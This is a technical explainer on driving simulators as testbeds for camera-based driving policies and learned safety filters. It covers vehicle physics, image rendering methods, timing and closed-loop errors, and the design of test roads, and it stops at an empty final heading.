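# Driving simulators as testbeds for camera-based driving policies and learned safety filters

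## What driving simulators, driving policies and safety filters are

A driving simulator is a program that calculates how a car moves along a road and produces the readings its sensors would give, especially camera images. Researchers and carmakers use simulators to train and test driving policies. A driving policy is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and the car's speed into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into a short planned path for a simpler controller to follow. Learned policies drive well much of the time but sometimes crash, so engineers often put a safety filter between the policy and the car. The filter lets ordinary commands through and changes those that would lead to a failure such as a collision. In a simulator, engineers can run the policy and the filter together on as many roads as their computers can handle, without risk of injuring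 anyone.

### One cycle of a simulated drive

As a simulated car approaches a left-hand bend at 50 km/h, the simulator stores its exact position, heading and speed, along with the shape of the road and the position of every other road user. Together these make up the true state. The simulator uses this state to render the image that a camera behind the windscreen would capture, for example with game-style graphics or a 3D model fitted to recordings of a real street. The policy takes this image and returns a command, such as slight left steering and steady throttle.

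If the car has a safety filter, the command goes there next. The filter estimates whether the car could still stay on the road and avoid obstacles after carrying out the command. If so, it passes the command through unchanged. If not, for example because 50 km/h is too fast for this bend, it substitutes another command, such as braking and steering more sharply. The simulator applies the final command to its model of the car, moves the car and the surrounding traffic forward by a fraction of a second, and produces the next picture from the new position, which starts the cycle again.

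The nominal policy is the driver whose commands the filter checks, which can be a network or a person. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), people drove with a steering wheel and pedals in Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing simulator, while a filter corrected their commands.

Timing varies between simulators. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes a racing competition in which each cycle covers about 20 milliseconds of simulated time, and the server waits 10 milliseconds of real time for the driving program's answer. If no answer arrives, the car continues with the previous command, so a slow program drives on outdated decisions, much as it would on a real car. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer cycle of 100 milliseconds. Its policy, adapted from the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, outputs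 eight future positions covering the next four seconds and leaves the steering and pedals to a controller.

Driving policies vary widely in size. Around 1990, Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, steered a van with a network that took 30-by-32-pixel images as input and had five hidden units. The camera-only policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) has 68 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

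Whoever sets up a test decides how much of the true state the policy receives. TORCS, the open-source racing game behind the competition, originally let driving programs read all of its internal data, including the full layout of the track and the position and speed of every opponent. Loiacono and colleagues point out that this made fair comparison difficult, because two programs might use different information. The organisers therefore moved the drivers into separate programs that received only a fixed list of sensor readings. The same concern applies to camera-based driving, because a controller that reads the true state, called a privileged controller, has a far easier job than one that must work out from pixels where the road goes.

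### Why small errors add up in a closed loop

The cycle above is a closed loop because the policy's actions change the images it receives next. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded images in their original order, so its output cannot affect which image comes next. The tester compares that output with what the human driver did.

Suppose a policy pulls slightly to the right, enough to move the car ten centimetres sideways every second. The open-loop test hardly shows this, because every picture comes from a car that a person kept in the middle of the lane. The policy makes the same tiny error each time and the average error stays tiny, even over an hour of recordings. In the closed loop the drift accumulates, so the car is half a metre off centre after five seconds. After nine seconds, an ordinary car in an ordinary lane has its wheels on the line. By then the camera is also recording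 views that a careful human driver never produced, so the policy may well start making larger errors.

The problem dates back to the earliest work on learned driving. Pomerleau noticed that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains that, in the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps rather than linearly. But a policy that has learned to steer back towards the centre corrects its own small errors, which improves its results in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop one.

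Log replay only partly closes the loop. The tested car's actions change its own view of the road, but the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. Gao and colleagues mention an odd consequence, in which a car that stops correctly and then sets off late is hit from behind by a recorded car that cannot react.

### What counts as a safety filter

Oh and colleagues define a safety filter as an automated process that continuously monitors the system and, when necessary, modifies a proposed action to prevent a future failure. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, divide the filter into a fallback policy focused on safety, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed command, and an intervention scheme that determines which command reaches the car. In their example, a car has an obstacle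 ahead, and the monitor tracks how much room would be left if the car started braking now. When that room runs low, the filter blends braking into the policy's command.

The definition includes the word "future" because a safety filter has to act while a crash can still be avoided. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. A filter that waited for contact, or even for a very small gap, would act too late.

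The designer of a safety filter also has to define failure. Oh and colleagues, who work on a race track, define it as being outside the track boundaries or touching another car. The designer also has to specify the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the filter should work, including road grip, sensor quality and speed. Borquez and Fisac stress that the filter keeps acting outside this domain but without any guarantee. For example, a filter whose model assumes dry asphalt will still issue corrections on a wet track, but they may come too late.

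There are several ways to make a car safer without a filter. One is to train the policy to be safe, for instance by penalising collisions. Its caution is then encoded in the network's weights along with everything else it has learned, and nothing checks its output while the car is moving. A filter is separate from the policy and can treat it as a black box. Hobbs and colleagues say this spares engineers from repeating the safety verification each time they change the policy. They add that such a mechanism should not replace all confidence in the policy itself.

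An alarm also differs from a safety filter, because it only warns the operator, while a filter can change the action. The same paper opens with an example. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This second system is effectively a safety filter, with the human pilot as its nominal policy.

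A fixed emergency-brake rule does take action, so it comes closer to being a safety filter. One such rule is "brake fully if anything is within 15 metres". This is needlessly early at 20 km/h, when a car on a dry road can stop in about two metres, and far too late at 100 km/h, when it needs more than 40 metres. The rule also ignores the command it overrides, so it brakes even if the driver is already steering clear. If engineers make the trigger distance depend on speed and available grip, and make the rule account for the driver's command, it gradually becomes a filter, so I would not draw a sharp line between the two.

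The speed cap in Lao Siji is a harder case. The network proposes a path, and ordinary code outside the network decides how fast the car follows it. This code uses the lowest of three speeds: a general target based on the car's current and planned speed, a limit for the curve ahead, and a limit for the vehicle in front. The last limit comes from openpilot's car-following controller, which uses the network's estimate of that vehicle. Gao and colleagues say that safety in the direction of travel depends on this estimate and this rule, not on anything the policy learned in simulation.

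Lao Siji's cap seems best classed as a speed restriction rather than a safety filter. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists an independently enforced speed restriction and an independently evaluated safety filter as separate kinds of barrier. There is a fair case for calling the cap a filter, because it sits outside the policy's plan, changes what the car does in order to prevent a collision, and has no effect when the road ahead is clear. It is a hand-written rule, but a filter's fallback can be as simple as braking. However, the cap's job is to keep a gap, as adaptive cruise control does. It may slow the car when the policy's own speed would have been harmless, and it includes no explicit test of whether the proposed command would leave a way out. It is also not fully independent, because it relies on the network it is supposed to restrain, and if that network fails to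 detect the vehicle in front, so does the cap. The cap would become a filter if it calculated the highest speed from which the car could still stop should the vehicle in front brake as hard as possible, and left any lower speed alone. Even then, it would guard only against hitting that vehicle, not against leaving the road.

### Simulators, datasets, games and test tracks

A dataset of recorded drives contains only what the cameras captured on the route the human drove. If a driving policy brakes where the human did not, the dataset has no images of what happens next. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, still regard real recordings as the foundation of training, but note that they are expensive to collect and capture dangerous events only by chance. A dataset can also be turned into a simulator. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning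 Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, used about an hour and a half of driving and shifted the recorded images to nearby viewpoints, so that a simulated car could deviate slightly from the recorded path. A run ended when the car strayed too far.

Video games already have the physics, the graphics and the closed loop, but they usually give researchers too little access. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, complain that Grand Theft Auto V offers little control over the environment, few ways to script a situation and no detailed report when a car breaks a traffic rule. Modifying a game can also lead to legal trouble. Weiss and Behl (2020), in *DeepRacing*, report that two projects received cease-and-desist letters from the publisher of Grand Theft Auto V after modifying the game to extract data. Weiss and Behl used a Formula One game instead, because it broadcasts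 race data over the network and does not need to be modified.

A physical test track has real tyres, light and cameras, which no simulator can match, but a crash there can wreck a real car. When Wang and colleagues moved their policies to a full-size car, they drove at about 15 km/h for safety, half the speed at which they had recorded their data. Some situations are too dangerous to test at any speed, such as a child running into the road, an example given by Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

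### Why learned filters need crashes

A learned safety filter has to distinguish situations in which a car can still avoid a crash from those in which it can't. Training it requires examples of both, including crashes and the seconds before them. Human driving data contains very few crashes, and causing more on real roads would be dangerous. A simulator can produce them without hurting anyone and be reset after each one.

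The examples also need labels, which a program can compute from the simulator's true state. CARLA reports the exact location and outline of every moving object, the force of collisions, and how much of the car is over a pavement or a wrong-way lane. The program can use this information to mark each moment as failed or not failed and measure how far the car was from failing, without a person looking at the images. The filter can learn from these labels during training and then work from the camera alone.

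Repeatable trials let testers check whether a safety filter's intervention was necessary. If a filter brakes on a real road and no crash follows, testers can't tell whether it prevented one. In a simulator, they can return the car to the same position and speed, switch the filter off and see whether it crashes. Repeating this test many times shows how often the filter prevents a crash and how often it interferes with a safe command, a tendency engineers call conservatism. The comparison is fair only if traffic and any random events are the same in both runs.

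### From racing games to reconstructed streets

Researchers used simulated roads before racing games made them popular. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a network on 1,200 artificial road images and then had it steer a real van. TORCS, a racing game that appeared in 1997, became a common testbed, and Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer from images in another, Super Tux Kart. These games had no pedestrians, junctions or traffic rules. CARLA, an open simulator built on a commercial game engine and released in 2017, included all three in two small towns.

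CARLA is still in use. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a standard research platform and uses six of its maps. Xu and colleagues list two newer kinds of simulator alongside hand-built ones like CARLA. One kind reconstructs real places in 3D. The other is a generative world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a given action. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, the closed-loop benchmarks on which Gao and colleagues tested Lao Siji, all use reconstructed scenes. GAIA-2 is a generative world model. Other simulators, such as Waymax and GPUDrive, mainly compute where road users are and don't produce realistic camera images. This makes them very fast, but they can't be used on their own to test a policy that drives from images. Carmakers also have their own simulators. Gasgoo's *XPENG Upgrades X-World With Virtual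 City and Real-Time Simulation* (November 2026) reported that the Chinese manufacturer XPENG had added a virtual city to its simulator.

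## How a simulator moves the car and produces camera images

Moving the car is simpler than producing the camera image, and the most basic way of doing it takes four short equations.

### Moving the car

The kinematic bicycle model replaces the car with one front wheel and one rear wheel, each in the middle of its axle. It assumes that both wheels roll exactly where they point and never slide sideways. Four numbers describe the car: the position of the rear axle (x and y), the heading ψ and the speed v. Two commands change them, the steering angle δ of the front wheel and the acceleration a. If L is the distance between the axles and Δt is the length of a time step, the simulator updates the car as follows:

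- new x = x + v · cos ψ · Δt
- new y = y + v · sin ψ · Δt
- new ψ = ψ + (v / L) · tan δ · Δt
- new v = v + a · Δt

Suppose a car enters a left-hand bend at a steady 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with its front wheels turned δ = 3 degrees to the left. Its axles are L = 2.7 metres apart, and the time step is 0.1 seconds. In one step the car moves 1.39 metres forward, and its heading changes by (13.9 / 2.7) × tan 3° × 0.1 = 0.027 radians, about 1.5 degrees. If the driver holds the steering wheel still, the car follows a circle with a radius of L / tan δ, about 51.5 metres.

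A kinematic model is often good enough for gentle driving. VISTA, an open simulator from MIT that reuses recorded video, uses one to move its virtual car (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*).

### When the tyres slip

In the kinematic model, the radius of the circle depends only on the steering angle and the length of the car, so the car follows the same circle at any speed. On a real road speed matters, because following a circle of radius R at speed v takes a sideways acceleration of v² / R. In the bend above that is 3.7 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. At 100 km/h it would be 15 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can supply, and a real car would slide off the outside of the bend.

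A dynamic model calculates the tyre forces. A tyre pushes sideways only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel, and the angle between the two is the slip angle, α. At small angles the force is roughly C · α, where C is the tyre's cornering stiffness. At larger angles the force levels off, because it can't exceed μ · F_z, the friction coefficient of the road times the load on the tyre. The simulator adds up the forces from all the tyres to calculate how the car speeds up, drifts sideways and rotates. The car's state therefore includes two more numbers, its sideways speed and its rate of rotation.

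Braking and cornering draw on the same limited grip. If F_x is the braking force and F_y the cornering force, then √(F_x² + F_y²) can't exceed μ · F_z. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, the car in the 50 km/h bend can still brake at about 6.9 m/s². On a wet road with μ = 0.4, it can brake at only about 1.2 m/s². A safety filter tuned on a kinematic model would treat both cases the same and might brake hard in both, which would make the car slide on the wet road.

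Tyre grip also depends on load. Braking shifts weight onto the front tyres, which leaves the rear tyres with less grip and can make the back of the car swing out. A dynamic model can reproduce this, but only if someone has measured the tyres, the weight distribution and the road surface. With the wrong friction coefficient, it will be inaccurate in the same situations where it was meant to improve on the simpler model.

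### Time steps and collisions

A simulator also introduces errors by dividing time into steps. The update above moves the car along its old heading for the whole step, so the car turns slightly late. After one second in the bend, a car on the true circle would be 1.86 metres to the left of its original line, but ten steps of 0.1 seconds put it at 1.68 metres. Steps of 0.01 seconds reduce the error from about 18 centimetres to about 2. Many engines therefore run the physics in short substeps and produce images less often.

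Collision detection also depends on the step. After each step, the engine checks whether any two solid shapes overlap. A car that is 4.5 metres long and moves 1.39 metres per step can't jump over a pedestrian, but the corner of its bumper can clip a post between two checks without overlapping it at either one. If engineers use contact as the label for failure, a missed graze goes into the training data as a safe pass.

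### How an engine pairs physics with graphics

Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGDrive, an open simulator, in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*. Every object in it, from lane lines to vehicles, has two internal models. The physical model is a plain box with properties such as wheel friction, suspension stiffness and damping. Bullet, an open physics engine, moves these boxes and detects when they touch. The rendering model is the detailed shape with textures and reflections, which Panda3D, a game engine, draws for the camera.

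The policy sends PGDrive two numbers between −1 and 1. The simulator multiplies the first by 40 to get a steering angle in degrees, so the 3-degree turn above corresponds to 0.075. A positive second number sets the engine power, up to 460 horsepower, and a negative one applies the brakes. The simulator then advances the scene by 0.1 seconds and returns the new observations.

PGDrive also uses contact between boxes to detect when the car has left the road, which it records when a wheel's box touches the box of a solid white line. Its simulated laser scanner similarly finds where each beam meets a box. Because the boxes are simple, PGDrive could run 500 steps per second on one PC without drawing anything. Li and colleagues measured about 25 steps per second at the time for CARLA, which renders a far more detailed world.

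This design allows the two models to disagree. A camera image may show a wing mirror hitting a bollard that the car's box never touches. A learned filter trained on such images gets the image from one model and the failure label from the other.

### Simulators that wait and simulators that don't

PGDrive pauses the simulation until the policy returns an action, and CARLA can do the same. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built CARLA as a server, which runs the world and renders it in the Unreal game engine, and a client, which sends the driving commands and can also change the weather or reset the scene. The server waits for the client before each step in synchronous mode but keeps running without waiting in asynchronous mode.

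A simulator that waits for the policy to respond makes tests repeatable, but it also hides the policy's processing delay. If a policy takes 0.3 seconds to process an image, a real car at 50 km/h travels more than four metres in that time, while the simulated car stays where it is. To get a fair result, testers have to measure the delay on the car's own computer and delay each command in the simulator by the same amount.

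A commercial game usually keeps running while the driving program computes its next action. In *Ignition*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) drove a car in Assetto Corsa with a program that took screenshots of the game window, passed each one through a network and sent the output to a virtual joystick. The race continued while the network was computing. This is closer to real driving, but the delay depends on the tester's graphics card, so another laboratory may not be able to repeat the result.

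AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, has a core program that keeps track of simulated time and sends requests over a network to separate services for the policy, the physics, the traffic and the camera images. These services can run on different machines, even in different data centres, and researchers can replace one without changing the others. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, for example, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) replaced AlpaSim's standard renderer with a neural network that generates video.

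The swap brought a new kind of delay, because the network generates frames in batches and needs the car's position in every frame of a batch before it starts. AlpaSim therefore gets a path from the policy and keeps the car on it until the batch ends, when the policy can choose again. In the main comparison, the policy chose a path every 533 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in that time, and neither a policy nor a safety filter can react to anything that appears along the way. Basant and colleagues want later models to generate one frame at a time.

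### What a camera does

Most of the methods for producing an image start from the same geometry. In the pinhole camera model, light from each point in the world travels in a straight line through a single hole and lands on a flat image. If a point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, it appears at

- u = f · X / Z + c_u
- v = f · Y / Z + c_v

where u and v are the pixel's column and row, f is the focal length measured in pixels, and (c_u, c_v) is the centre of the image. With f = 1,000, a post 20 metres ahead and one metre to the right appears 50 pixels right of centre. At 10 metres it appears 100 pixels right of centre.

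The focal length and the image centre are the camera's intrinsic parameters, which engineers usually collect in a matrix K. The extrinsic parameters give the camera's position and direction relative to the car. Both sets of parameters have to match those of the camera on the real car. If the simulated camera sits 10 centimetres higher than the real one, every patch of road appears lower in the image, and a network that has learned to judge distance from a patch's height in the image will misjudge distances. Wide-angle lenses also make straight lines look curved, so a simulator for such a camera needs a distortion model.

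### Game-engine graphics

CARLA and PGDrive draw their images the way video games do. Artists model each object as a mesh of triangles with colours and materials. In rasterization, the engine uses the camera equations to place the corners of each triangle in the image, fills in the pixels between them and keeps the nearest surface at each pixel. It then calculates each pixel's colour from the material and the lights. Ray tracing instead follows a line from the camera through each pixel until the line hits a surface, and may follow it onward to a light or a reflection. This handles mirrors, wet roads and soft shadows better, but takes more computation.

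MetaDrive, the successor to PGDrive, uses rasterization with deferred shading, which finds the visible surface at each pixel before calculating the light falling on it. In *ScenarioNet*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that moving images between the graphics card and main memory took longer than drawing them. Their simulator produced only 11 full-HD images a second when each one went from the card to main memory and back to the neural network, but 300 when the images stayed on the card.

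This method gives testers the most control. They can move the sun, add rain, put a child behind a parked van, or place the camera anywhere without degrading the image. The simulator can also supply perfect depth and object labels, because it computes each pixel from a known object. Most of the effort is manual, because someone has to model every kerb and shop front. CARLA had only about ten hand-made towns in 2020. The images are less varied than real ones, with repeated leaves and overly clean roads, and a policy trained on them may rely on details that no real street has.

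### Moving recorded images to a new viewpoint

VISTA starts from real video, so its kerbs and shop fronts are real. At each step it moves the virtual car, finds the recorded frame taken nearest to the car's new position, places that frame's pixels in 3D and projects them into the virtual camera. Amini and colleagues write out the chain for a single pixel p, in the case where the virtual camera is an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. Slightly simplified, it is

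- p_new = K_new · T · D(p) · K⁻¹ · p

From right to left, K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction, the depth D(p) sets how far along that direction the point lies, T moves the point into the new camera's frame of reference, and K_new projects it onto the new image.

If the camera moves half a metre to the right, the post from before, which was 20 metres ahead and one metre to the right, shifts from 50 pixels right of centre to 25. A building 100 metres away that started at the same pixel shifts only to 45. This difference uncovers a piece of street that the post used to hide. The original frame has no pixels showing that piece, so the simulator has to fill it in or leave a smear. A wrong depth estimate also bends objects, because it moves part of an object by the wrong amount.

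VISTA needs little preparation beyond the recorded drive, the camera's positions and an estimate of depth. It uses little memory and computing time because it handles only small changes of viewpoint. It works well for teaching a car to return to the middle of its lane, but it can't show a side street that the recording car drove past or make a recorded pedestrian step off the kerb. *ScenarioNet* describes the opposite trade-off. MetaDrive takes only the positions and speeds of road users from recorded drives and draws them as synthetic models, which loses the real appearance but lets every vehicle do something new.

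### Rebuilding a street in 3D

Neural reconstruction combines many recorded frames into one 3D model. The early version, the neural radiance field, stores the scene in a neural network. As Yan, Pi and colleagues (2024) explain in *OASim*, the network takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To produce one pixel, the simulator samples points along a line from the camera and mixes their colours, giving more weight to dense points and less to the points behind them. Training adjusts the network until its images match the recorded ones.

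Doing this for every pixel is slow, because each line needs many calls to the network. Gaussian splatting instead stores the scene as millions of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. The simulator projects the blobs into the image as fuzzy ellipses, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. Suppose the nearest blob at a pixel has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one has an opacity of 0.5. The nearest blob supplies 60% of the pixel's colour, and the next one supplies half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20% for whatever is behind them. This method suits ordinary graphics hardware and runs fast enough for closed-loop driving.

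NuRec, the standard renderer in AlpaSim, uses Gaussian splatting and takes about 75 minutes to fit the blobs for each scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026), also from NVIDIA, cuts this to about 1.5 seconds for a drive of 10 to 20 seconds. It uses a network trained on about 40,000 recorded clips to predict the blobs directly. The network takes images from up to five cameras, estimates how far away each part of each image is, places blobs at those points and sorts them into a fixed layer and a moving one. The sky is a separate image wrapped around the scene. The result is a little less sharp than the slow version, but 75 minutes per scene is too slow for a carmaker with thousands of recorded drives.

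Because moving road users have their own layer, testers can delay a car or send it along another path. Changing the weather is much harder, because the blobs' colours include the lighting from the original recording. *Instant NuRec* describes the movement of each blob with three points joined by straight lines, which is too coarse to capture the swing of a walking pedestrian's legs. The network also needs further training before it can handle a camera arrangement very different from those in its training data, such as one with only fisheye lenses.

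The bigger weakness is that the images get worse when the car leaves the recorded path. If the camera recorded only one side of a parked van, the model can't reliably render the other. The images start to blur, with ghostly edges and floating fragments. Basant and colleagues measured this by re-rendering paths from closed-loop drives and grouping them by distance from the recorded path. They scored the results with Fréchet video distance, which compares statistics of rendered and real video and is lower when the two are more alike. NuRec did about as well as their video generator near the recorded path and much worse further out.

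The usual AlpaSim scoring allows for this by counting a collision or a departure from the road only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path. The car can still go farther, so if it swerves 5 metres and hits a wall, the crash won't appear in the results. The limit keeps bad images from deciding the score, but it makes safety filters harder to test. A single lane change moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways, so an emergency swerve can easily end more than 4 metres from the path, where crashes aren't counted.

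### Generating the video

OmniDreams, the network that Basant and colleagues connected to AlpaSim, generates each image during the drive instead of storing the street. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes the noise, here in two steps, to produce a picture. Four inputs guide it: a real image for the start of the drive; a text description of the weather and light; a simple drawing of the simulator's state from the camera's position, with lane lines and boxes for the other road users; and a memory of the frames it has just produced.

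The drawing keeps the video consistent with the physics. When the policy steers left, the simulator moves the car and redraws the lines and boxes from the new position, and the network generates a street scene that follows them. Testers can change the text to turn a dry afternoon into a snowstorm, or move a box to make another car cut in. Inserting an unusual object is harder. When the researchers painted one into the first image, the drawing had no box for it and the video became inconsistent. They had to train another version of the network with some boxes missing, so that it learned to keep an object moving without one.

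OmniDreams needs a lot of computing power. On a single NVIDIA GB300, a current data-centre chip, it produces 68 frames a second for one camera. With four cameras, one chip produces only 12 frames a second, and NVIDIA used 16 chips to reach 105. To gain speed, the researchers also replaced the last stage of the network with a lighter one, and the Fréchet video distance worsened from 24.8 to 45.4.

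Because each image depends on earlier generated ones, small flaws build up, as steering errors do in a closed loop. Basant and colleagues split 20-second drives into four parts and found that the distance from real video grew from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. After an earlier stage of training, the figure for the last five seconds was 409.2, so later training reduced the problem, and they report decent quality even after several minutes. The memory is also short. The one-camera version uses only the first image and the last 24 frames, which cover less than a second. If a parked van goes out of view and comes back later, the simulator's drawing will put it in the right place, but its colour may change.

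According to *Point as Skeleton* (Wong, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a video network draws moving cars better when its input includes where they will be a moment later. Without that information it averages over the possibilities, and slow cars tend to freeze. In a closed loop, however, those future positions aren't settled, because the policy may brake after seeing the next image. The paper's generator draws the current frame using a forecast of the next few positions, then discards everything it calculated from the forecast before moving on. It also uses a rough 3D cloud of coloured points from the recorded drive, which keeps the street from drifting.

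They then made the car change lanes where the recorded car had not, and checked whether the vehicles in the generated images were where the simulator had put them. The overlap was about 60%, against 42% to 46% for two older generators that produce single images. Both outlines in the comparison were estimates, so perfect overlap isn't a realistic target. The check matters for learned safety filters because the simulator computes "collision" or "no collision" from its own boxes. If a car in the image is half a metre away from its box, the filter learns from an image and a label that are based on different positions of the car.

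A generator can also repair reconstructed scenes. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams that starts from a damaged NuRec image instead of noise and removes the blur and ghosting. The repaired street looks convincing, but the parts the recording car didn't see are generated and may not match the real street.

### Flat drawings and simulations without images

If the policy doesn't need a realistic picture, the simulator can just draw a raster view, which shows the road, lane lines and other vehicles as flat coloured shapes, usually from above. MetaDrive can produce one from its map and list of objects, and a tester can change anything in the view by editing that data. Drawing it takes very little computation, and some researchers train policies directly on such views. But a raster view can only show what is in the simulator's state, so brake lights, glare and a cyclist's glance over the shoulder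 are missing unless somebody adds them.

Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, go further and leave out the image. Many driving networks have two parts. An encoder turns the camera images into a latent state, and later layers use that state to detect objects and plan a path. FlowSim predicts the next latent state directly:

- Z_t = f(Z_{t−1}, A_t, M_t, e_t)

Here Z is the latent state, A describes the other road users, M is the map and e is the change in the car's own position and speed. Wu and colleagues ran the encoder on consecutive images from real drives and trained f to predict each latent state from the one before. The later layers then plan from the predicted state as they would from an encoded camera image.

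One step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. In the same tests, two reconstruction methods took 0.13 and 0.45 seconds per image, and DreamForge, a video generator from 2024, took more than 12 minutes to reach a point four seconds ahead. OmniDreams generates video faster than DreamForge, though it runs on much newer chips.

FlowSim works for only one encoder at a time, so a laboratory that retrains its policy's encoder must also retrain the simulator. Most of the results come from recorded traffic. Wu and colleagues show the closed loop in a single 5.5-second example, in which a car that had stopped at a red light keeps driving. A more serious limit for safety work is that the encoder never processes a new image during the simulation, so a test can't detect that low sun blinds it or that it overlooks a pedestrian in an unusual coat. FlowSim can test how a policy plans, on the assumption that the policy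 sees new situations much as it saw the recorded ones.

### When a realistic image still changes the output

A driving network may react to details that people don't notice, such as the texture of the asphalt or the sharpness of distant edges. A simulated image that looks like a photograph can therefore lead the network to a different plan than a real camera image of the same scene would.

Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the same network, UniAD, real and reconstructed images of the same moments. UniAD uses several consecutive frames. When only the latest frame was a reconstruction, its planned path for the next three seconds shifted by 0.31 metres on average. When the earlier frames were reconstructions too, the path shifted by 0.61 metres and its end point by 1.19 metres. With another network, TransFuser, and another reconstruction method, the end point four seconds ahead shifted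 by 1.6 metres. A car in an ordinary lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, but these shifts include differences along the road, which matter less for staying in the lane.

The renderer reproduced recorded moments in these tests, so the missing far side of a parked van can't explain the result. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the comparison between rendered and real images doesn't depend on that method. The test of the idea is imperfect because the rendering visibly blurred the lane boundaries in at least one example, and a person looking closely might have noticed that something was wrong.

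In a second case, the generated video from Wong and colleagues had the best image scores in their comparison, including a Fréchet video distance of 58.3, but UniAD's object detection score fell by about a third, from 37.98 on the original images to 25.59 on the generated ones. The planned path was barely affected, with the average error three seconds ahead rising from 1.65 to 1.83 metres. Perhaps the planner relies heavily on the car's own speed and direction, which are the same in both sets. A test of the path alone would have rated the generated video nearly equal to the original, even though a safety filter that depends on detecting the car in front would have been less reliable on it.

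Image scores can also worsen sharply while a network's results change little. When NVIDIA fitted the lighter last stage to OmniDreams, the video distance almost doubled, but a separate detection network's score fell only from 0.400 to 0.376, and a lane detector's from 0.828 to 0.813. Image scores don't measure how a particular network will respond.

Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez encountered an extreme case of this problem in 2018. Their network had acceptable average errors on images from Assetto Corsa but drove badly. When they mapped which pixels influenced its throttle command, the maps looked like random noise, and they concluded that the network had learned to recognise tiny rendering artefacts instead of the road. They shrank the images and removed the colour to get rid of these artefacts.

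A more useful standard of realism for testing a policy is whether the policy gives the same output for a simulated image as for a real one taken from the same place. By that standard, a simulator can be good enough for one network and misleading for another, or good enough for planning and misleading for detection. The standard is hard to check in the dangerous positions that engineers build simulators to explore, because the check requires a real image from the same position and nobody has recorded one there.

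## How test tracks and traffic scenarios are designed

A track is only the road itself, with its bends, width, slope and surface. A scenario adds other road users and fixes where everyone starts and how those other road users behave, so that testers can repeat the same event. A benchmark is a fixed set of scenarios with a scoring rule. People often confuse the three, which makes results sound broader than they are. For example, lapping an empty circuit without a mistake shows that a policy can follow that circuit, but doesn't test whether it can give way to other road users.

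### What the shape of a road tests

The curvature of a bend is one divided by its radius. Since a bend of radius R takes a sideways acceleration of v² / R, the highest speed for it is

- v = √(a · R)

where a is the sideways acceleration available. With a = 4 m/s² and R = 50 metres, the limit is 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h. Doubling the radius raises it only to 20 m/s. A bend of constant radius mostly tests steering. If the radius shrinks from 100 metres to 50 partway round, the car has to slow from 20 m/s to 14.1, which takes 25 metres of braking at 4 m/s². The policy therefore has to notice the tighter part well before it gets there.

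The road surface limits the lateral acceleration a car can reach. Dry tyres can supply about twice the 4 m/s² used here, and a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows just about enough. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2, the maximum speed for the same bend drops to 9.9 m/s. Testers should change the rendered image along with the friction. If the road turns to ice in the physics but still looks dry, a camera-based policy has no visual cue to slow down.

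Camber is the sideways slope of the road. With a 5% slope towards the inside of the bend, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration into the turn, which raises the maximum cornering speed from 14.1 to 15.0 m/s. The same slope towards the outside lowers it to 13.2 m/s. Camber is hard to see in an image, so it tests how well the policy copes when the car drifts more than expected.

A car in an ordinary lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, so the lane's width determines how precisely it must be driven. On a race circuit, the width also gives the driver a choice of line. If a car can use six metres of width in a 90-degree bend, it can start on the outside, touch the inside and run wide again. This line has a radius of about 67 metres instead of 50, which allows a speed of 16.4 m/s.

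Sight distance can limit safe speed more than grip does. Suppose a hedge stands 1.5 metres inside the camera's path around the 50-metre bend. The camera can see about √(8 × 50 × 1.5) = 24.5 metres along the path. At 14.1 m/s, a car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop. It can get round the bend at that speed, but it will hit a broken-down car hidden behind the hedge. To stop in time, it has to enter the bend at about 13 m/s.

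### Circuits, towns and generated roads

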